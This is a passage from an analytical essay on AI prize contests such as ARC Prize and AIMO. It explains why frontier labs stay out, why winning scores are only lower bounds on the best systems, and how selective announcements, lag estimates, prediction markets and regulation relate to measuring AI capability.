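Publication terms are the best-supported explanation for the absence. MindsAI turned down a prize over them, NVIDIA enters contests and has little to lose by publishing, and the tests that frontier developers join let them keep their training methods secret. Developers can easily avoid contests with such terms because they can get publicity elsewhere. First Proof's second round suggests that they also care about being able to show their best system.

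Prize money explains very little by itself, and fear of losing doesn't fit OpenAI's behaviour. The offline rule and the computing limit are barriers for the largest closed models, but the Kaggle contests impose both alongside a publication requirement, so the cases can't show how much the two matter on their own. A contest that allowed closed models over the internet but required entrants to publish their training methods would help separate these effects.

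The companies may also never have seriously considered entering, because their best models can't win under the current rules.

### Attempts to bring developers in

Organisers have tried several ways of including closed models, and each gives up some openness. ARC Prize tests closed models separately from its open-source prize, so the public gets a comparable score but doesn't learn how the model works. ARC Prize also accepts that some hidden puzzles may leak over time. It replaces the benchmark roughly once a year and watches the gap between scores on public and hidden puzzles, since a shrinking gap could mean models have seen the hidden ones.

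First Proof requires more disclosure. It allows closed models but publishes everything else, including the prompts, the logs and the wrong answers. Readers still can't inspect the models, and a company could make the test impossible to repeat by changing or withdrawing its model. Because the models must be publicly available, the results also may not reflect the best systems that exist. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician, told Castelvecchi that it would have been good to see the three big labs' internal models tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

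First Proof might have attracted more companies if it had accepted models that mathematicians could not use, but the organisers' stated aim was to inform people about models they could use.

The AI Models Track at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) accepts internal models but doesn't give them awards. IOAI lets every entrant nominate a juror, which may reassure companies that they will be treated fairly, but it also gives them a voice in the judging.

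A US government programme offers developers a simpler arrangement. ANSI (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test submitted models on data that no model was trained on, beginning with three tasks, and publish the results. Developers get a comparison with other models without organising an evaluation themselves. There is no prize to justify asking for their code, so outsiders would probably learn little beyond the scores.

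Another option is to leave the rules alone and let open teams catch up. Rute worried in 2023 that a company might reach IMO gold with proprietary components, fail to qualify for AIMO's money, and leave other teams to spend a year reproducing the result. Renshaw replied that this sounded like a good outcome. Something close to this has since happened, as NVIDIA's open-weight system reached gold level a year after the first closed ones. This approach preserves openness, but open teams spend much of their effort repeating what a company has already done in private.

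AIMO has since become even less open to frontier developers' models. In June 2026, it announced a contest with six IMO-style problems and expert marking of the proofs (AIMO Prize, 2026). Entrants could use only base models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, which AIMO described as "fully open". This excluded even OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, whose weights are public but whose training data is not.

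## What a prize result can say about the best existing systems

A contest's winning score shows that the best existing system can do at least that well on the contest's problems. That system could be much better than the winner unless every strong system entered and no rule limited how well any of them did. Neither condition has held in the ARC or AIMO contests.

Call the winning score W, and let B be the best score any existing system could get on the same problems with whatever hardware and software suits it. The winner is one of the existing systems, so B is at least as high as W. Here is a made-up case in which it is higher:

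| System | Score on the contest machine | Score on its developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight system | 80% | 82% |
| Large closed system | 70% | 95% |

If the closed system stays out, the winning score is 80%, while the best existing system scores 95%. If the developer shrinks the system to fit the contest machine and enters it, it loses, and the winning score is still 80%. Persuading frontier developers to enter would therefore not be enough to make the winning score a good estimate of the best existing system's score. The organisers would also have to lift the limits on hardware and internet access.

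A contest can attract many teams and still leave out the best existing systems. ARC Prize's two Kaggle contests in 2026 drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, with no sign of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic among them.

You also can't tell from the winning score how much higher the best existing system scores. In 2024, o3-preview beat the ARC Prize winner by 34 points, but in 2026 the best closed model beat the ARC-AGI-2 winner by less than five.

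Luck makes the lower bound slightly less certain. Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% comes from 120 puzzles, so its standard error is about 2.6 points. The same system could easily score 89% or 94% on another equally hard set. Someone who needs a safer lower bound could use 87%.

A lower bound at least doesn't go out of date. NVARC's published 2025 system shows that a system from November 2025 could score about 24% on ARC-AGI-2. An upper bound from the same contest would have held for at most 15 days, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which it had almost certainly been running internally when the contest closed.

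### Why the bound doesn't hold for each company

The winning score is a lower bound on the score of the best system in the world. A particular company's model may score well below it, even if the company has a huge budget and the winner was a small team.

ARC-AGI-3 is a clear counterexample. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, while xAI's Grok 4.7, from September, scored 10.05% in ARC Prize's tests. Models from the same company can also score both below and above the winner. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, and its Claude Fable 5.2 scored over 97% with the more favourable harness.

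A low score doesn't prove that a model is incapable, either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8% with the standard harness, but about 95% on the easier public games with software from Zeng and colleagues. Grok 4.7 might also do much better with different software. Its 10.05% is a lower bound on what it can do, just as Tufa Labs' score is a lower bound on what the best system can do. Finding out what a particular company's model can do requires testing that model, preferably with more than one harness.

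### What an unclaimed prize means

To win a prize for passing a set score, a system has to reach the score within the contest's limits, and its owner has to enter and publish it. If nobody wins, no system has met all of these conditions, but one may still be able to reach the score.

The 85% mark on ARC-AGI-2 is the best-documented example. Nobody reached it in the 2025 contest, so the grand prize went unclaimed. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and by the 2026 contest's submission deadline on November 2, ARC Prize listed nine releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above 85%. The list begins with Fable 5, so an earlier model may have passed the mark first. On December 4, nearly six months after Fable 5's score, the public first learned that contest entries had also passed 85%.

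ARC Prize's 2026 grand prize was for the best write-up, so winning it is not in itself evidence that a system passed 85%, though Chen's score is.

The ARC-AGI-3 grand prize is still unclaimed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, and carries the money over to the next annual contest if nobody wins it. GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100%, but it did so in a test that the organisers ran with the Provider Adapter, and OpenAI has not published the model.

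AIMO's $5 million grand prize also appears to be unclaimed as of early December 2026. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an event announcement from the Japanese research institute NII, reports that AIMO had drawn over 4,000 teams that year and awarded over $2.5 million. That is about half the grand prize, so AIMO had evidently not paid it by July, and does not seem to have announced a winner since.

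When AIMO launched, the Oxford Mathematical Institute said the prize was for the first publicly shared model "capable of achieving" an IMO gold medal. By that description, NVIDIA's open-weight system would have a good claim, but AIMO Prize counts only results from competitions it has approved. The fact that the prize is unclaimed therefore doesn't even show that the public lacks a system good enough to win it.

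An unclaimed prize can be weak evidence that no existing system is good enough to win it. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some existing system can reach the required score. If one can, there is a 20% chance that its owner enters it, meets all the rules and wins this year. The prize then has a 90% chance of going unclaimed, 50% because no system is good enough and 40% because a good enough system doesn't win. If the year ends without a winner, the forecaster should lower the estimate only from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%.

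If the owner of a capable system instead had a 90% chance of winning, the same news should lower the estimate to 9%. An unclaimed prize is strong evidence about AI's abilities only when those who could win it are likely to try.

### Results that developers choose to announce

Contest results tend to make frontier systems look weaker than they are. Results that developers publish themselves can exaggerate the systems' reliability, because a company can announce its successes and keep its failures private.

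Suppose a model has a 30% chance of reaching gold level at any one olympiad, and its developer tries it on five and announces only the golds. The chance of at least one announcement is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Someone who saw only the announcement would probably think the model was much more reliable than it is.

If the proofs behind the announced gold are correct and nobody helped, the model did solve those problems. Selective announcement therefore doesn't invalidate a claim that AI can do something, but it makes estimates of how often the model succeeds too high.

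Developers also choose the conditions for their own tests. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model had solved 32% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, measured 11% with its own software. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* relays an explanation from Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than customers could. OpenAI's figure was therefore the better guide to what the company itself could do with the model, but customers could expect results closer to Epoch AI's.

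Neither FrontierMath score was a good guide to other kinds of mathematics. Glazer had expected OpenAI's larger o3 to win IMO gold easily because it had scored 25% on FrontierMath. But as far as the post's author knew, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem, despite a similar FrontierMath score. A contest result is likewise a lower bound on ability only for the kind of problem in the contest.

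A company can also choose which tests to mention. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. OpenAI published no score on GDPval, a benchmark of economically useful work. EconoTimes pointed out that the omission left open whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence, which depends on such work.

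Outsiders sometimes treat a developer's silence about results as evidence of failure. The FrontierMath post argues that OpenAI would probably have boasted about good IMO results for its o3 models, so the lack of an announcement suggested that they had done badly. This inference is reasonable for a model the company is already promoting, but not for one it is keeping secret, because it then has a reason to stay silent about good results too.

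Official grading prevents developers from marking their own answers too generously. They can still hide a bad result unless the organisers register the system beforehand and publish its score whatever happens, as AtCoder did by streaming its finals.

A company can wait to enter a contest until it expects to do well. OpenAI entered AtCoder's algorithm final only in 2026, when its system was good enough to win, so its official record there is one win and no losses.

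Outsiders also learn nothing from official grading about models that a developer never submits. The best announced score is usually closer to B than the winning contest score is, but it is only a lower bound on B, because a company may have a stronger model that it hasn't shown anyone.

### Estimating the gap from the lag

Another way to estimate the frontier is to start from the best open-weight models and add the progress closed models make during the lag. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to 14 × 4/12, or about 5 points, and a ten-month lag to about 12. The table also includes estimates for progress twice as fast with the same lag.

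| Lag | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| 10 months | 11.7 | 23.3 |

The choice of lag matters as much as the speed of progress. The four-month lag comes from general benchmarks and the ten-month lag from research mathematics, so the right figure depends on the task. Even for general benchmarks, Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which works out to between 1 and 6 points.

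Epoch AI also measured the gap directly, which provides a check on the method. The average lead in early 2026 was 8 points. The six-month lag from Epoch AI's stricter rule implies 7 points, which is closer to that figure than the 5 points that a four-month lag implies.

The gap in points can also grow much faster than the lag in months. Suppose closed models lead by four months, or 4.7 points, when their progress suddenly doubles to 28 points a year, while open-weight models continue at 14. Six months later, closed models have gained 14 points and open-weight models 7, so the gap has more than doubled to 11.7 points. But the lag has grown by only a month, because open-weight models have just reached a level that closed models passed five months earlier.

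Closed models have been passing through each level of capability faster. If AI speeds up research at the leading companies more than elsewhere, a steady lag would be poor evidence that open-weight models are keeping up.

Index points can't simply be added to a contest score, because the same lag can make almost no difference to scores on an old benchmark and a difference of most of the scale on a new one. In a little over four months between July and November 2026, OpenAI's best score rose by 1 point on ARC-AGI-1 and by 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where it was already above 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness, it rose by 62 points.

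Contest entries also differ from ordinary open-weight models. The contest's hardware limits them, but their designers can build them for one type of problem. Kimi K3, which is far too large for the contest's machine, scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's tests. Chen's entry scored about 31 points higher on the private set with far less hardware. The index gap between open and closed models would have been a very poor predictor of how far Chen's entry trailed GPT-6.2 Astra.

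The lag method is most useful for general-purpose models when nobody has tested the best closed ones on the task. If ARC Prize or another independent tester has published a recent score for a closed model, that score is better evidence than an estimate from the lag.

### Forecasts that depend on a prize

Forecasters can be right about what AI can do and still lose a bet on a prize. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed one on whether any AI would win an IMO gold medal in 2026. "Yes" was trading at 82 cents, an implied chance of about 82%. The market's rules named AIMO and another project, the IMO Grand Challenge, as the sources that would settle it. Traders therefore had to predict both whether an AI could win gold and whether one of these organisations would recognise a winner.

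Manifold's market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 45% at one point. According to its background text, the prize goes to the first fully open-source system to reach 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. ARC Prize later changed what "Grand Prize" meant, so forecasters also had to guess which award would count.

Good Judgment Open avoided most of this by asking what score the first-prize winner of the 2025 ARC Prize would get. It specified the source for the answer and what would happen if the organisers disqualified an entry. Such a question is about the contest, not AI in general. Someone who wants to forecast the frontier should ask about the best verified score of any system, open or closed, by a given date.

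ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If its first contest ends with low scores, those scores will show how well open systems do within the contest's limits, but closed models may already be much further ahead.

### Evaluations and regulation

An evaluator who cites a contest result should give the date, the hardware limit and whether closed models could enter, along with the best independently tested score from about the same time. For ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, the evaluator would report 72.56% for an open agent running offline and 100% for a closed model with its developer's preferred settings. A reader who saw only one of these scores would misjudge how good AI was at these games.

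To regulate the most capable models, a regulator needs tests of those models, including unreleased ones if the developer already uses them internally. Suppose a safety rule took effect once AI could score 85% on ARC-AGI-2. A regulator who relied on the contest would have applied the rule in December 2026, about six months after Claude Fable 5 passed that mark.

A contest is much more relevant to concerns about what criminals or small groups could do with freely available AI. The winners publish their systems, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a company can restrict or withdraw a closed model at any time.

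ARC puzzles are still an odd choice for either purpose, because a high score has no clear connection to harm. The FrontierMath post, written in a personal capacity by someone who works at the European AI Office, recommends testing abilities that lead more directly to danger, such as making biological weapons or automating AI research. It also suggests comparing AI with people in familiar jobs and competitions, because a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark means little to most readers.

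### What anyone can run cheaply

Prize contests are very good at measuring what people can do with published software and a small budget. Few other tests of AI combine hidden problems, equal hardware and published code. A closed model's score may be higher, but its developer can change the model or its price, and outsiders can't run it on their own machines.

On this measure, contest results improved greatly from 2025 to 2026. The best private score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91%. The cost was about 20 cents a puzzle in both years, if a run in 2026 cost the $50 that ARC Prize had allowed the year before. ARC Prize's 2026 results also include a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A year earlier, NVARC scored 27.64% on the semi-private set with a model about 50 times as large.

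The 20 cents excludes the cost of developing the system, although someone who downloads the finished version doesn't have to pay that. The system may also be useful for little besides ARC puzzles. AIMO entries built on general-purpose models such as gpt-oss-120b are probably more useful, because the same model can work on mathematics outside the contest.
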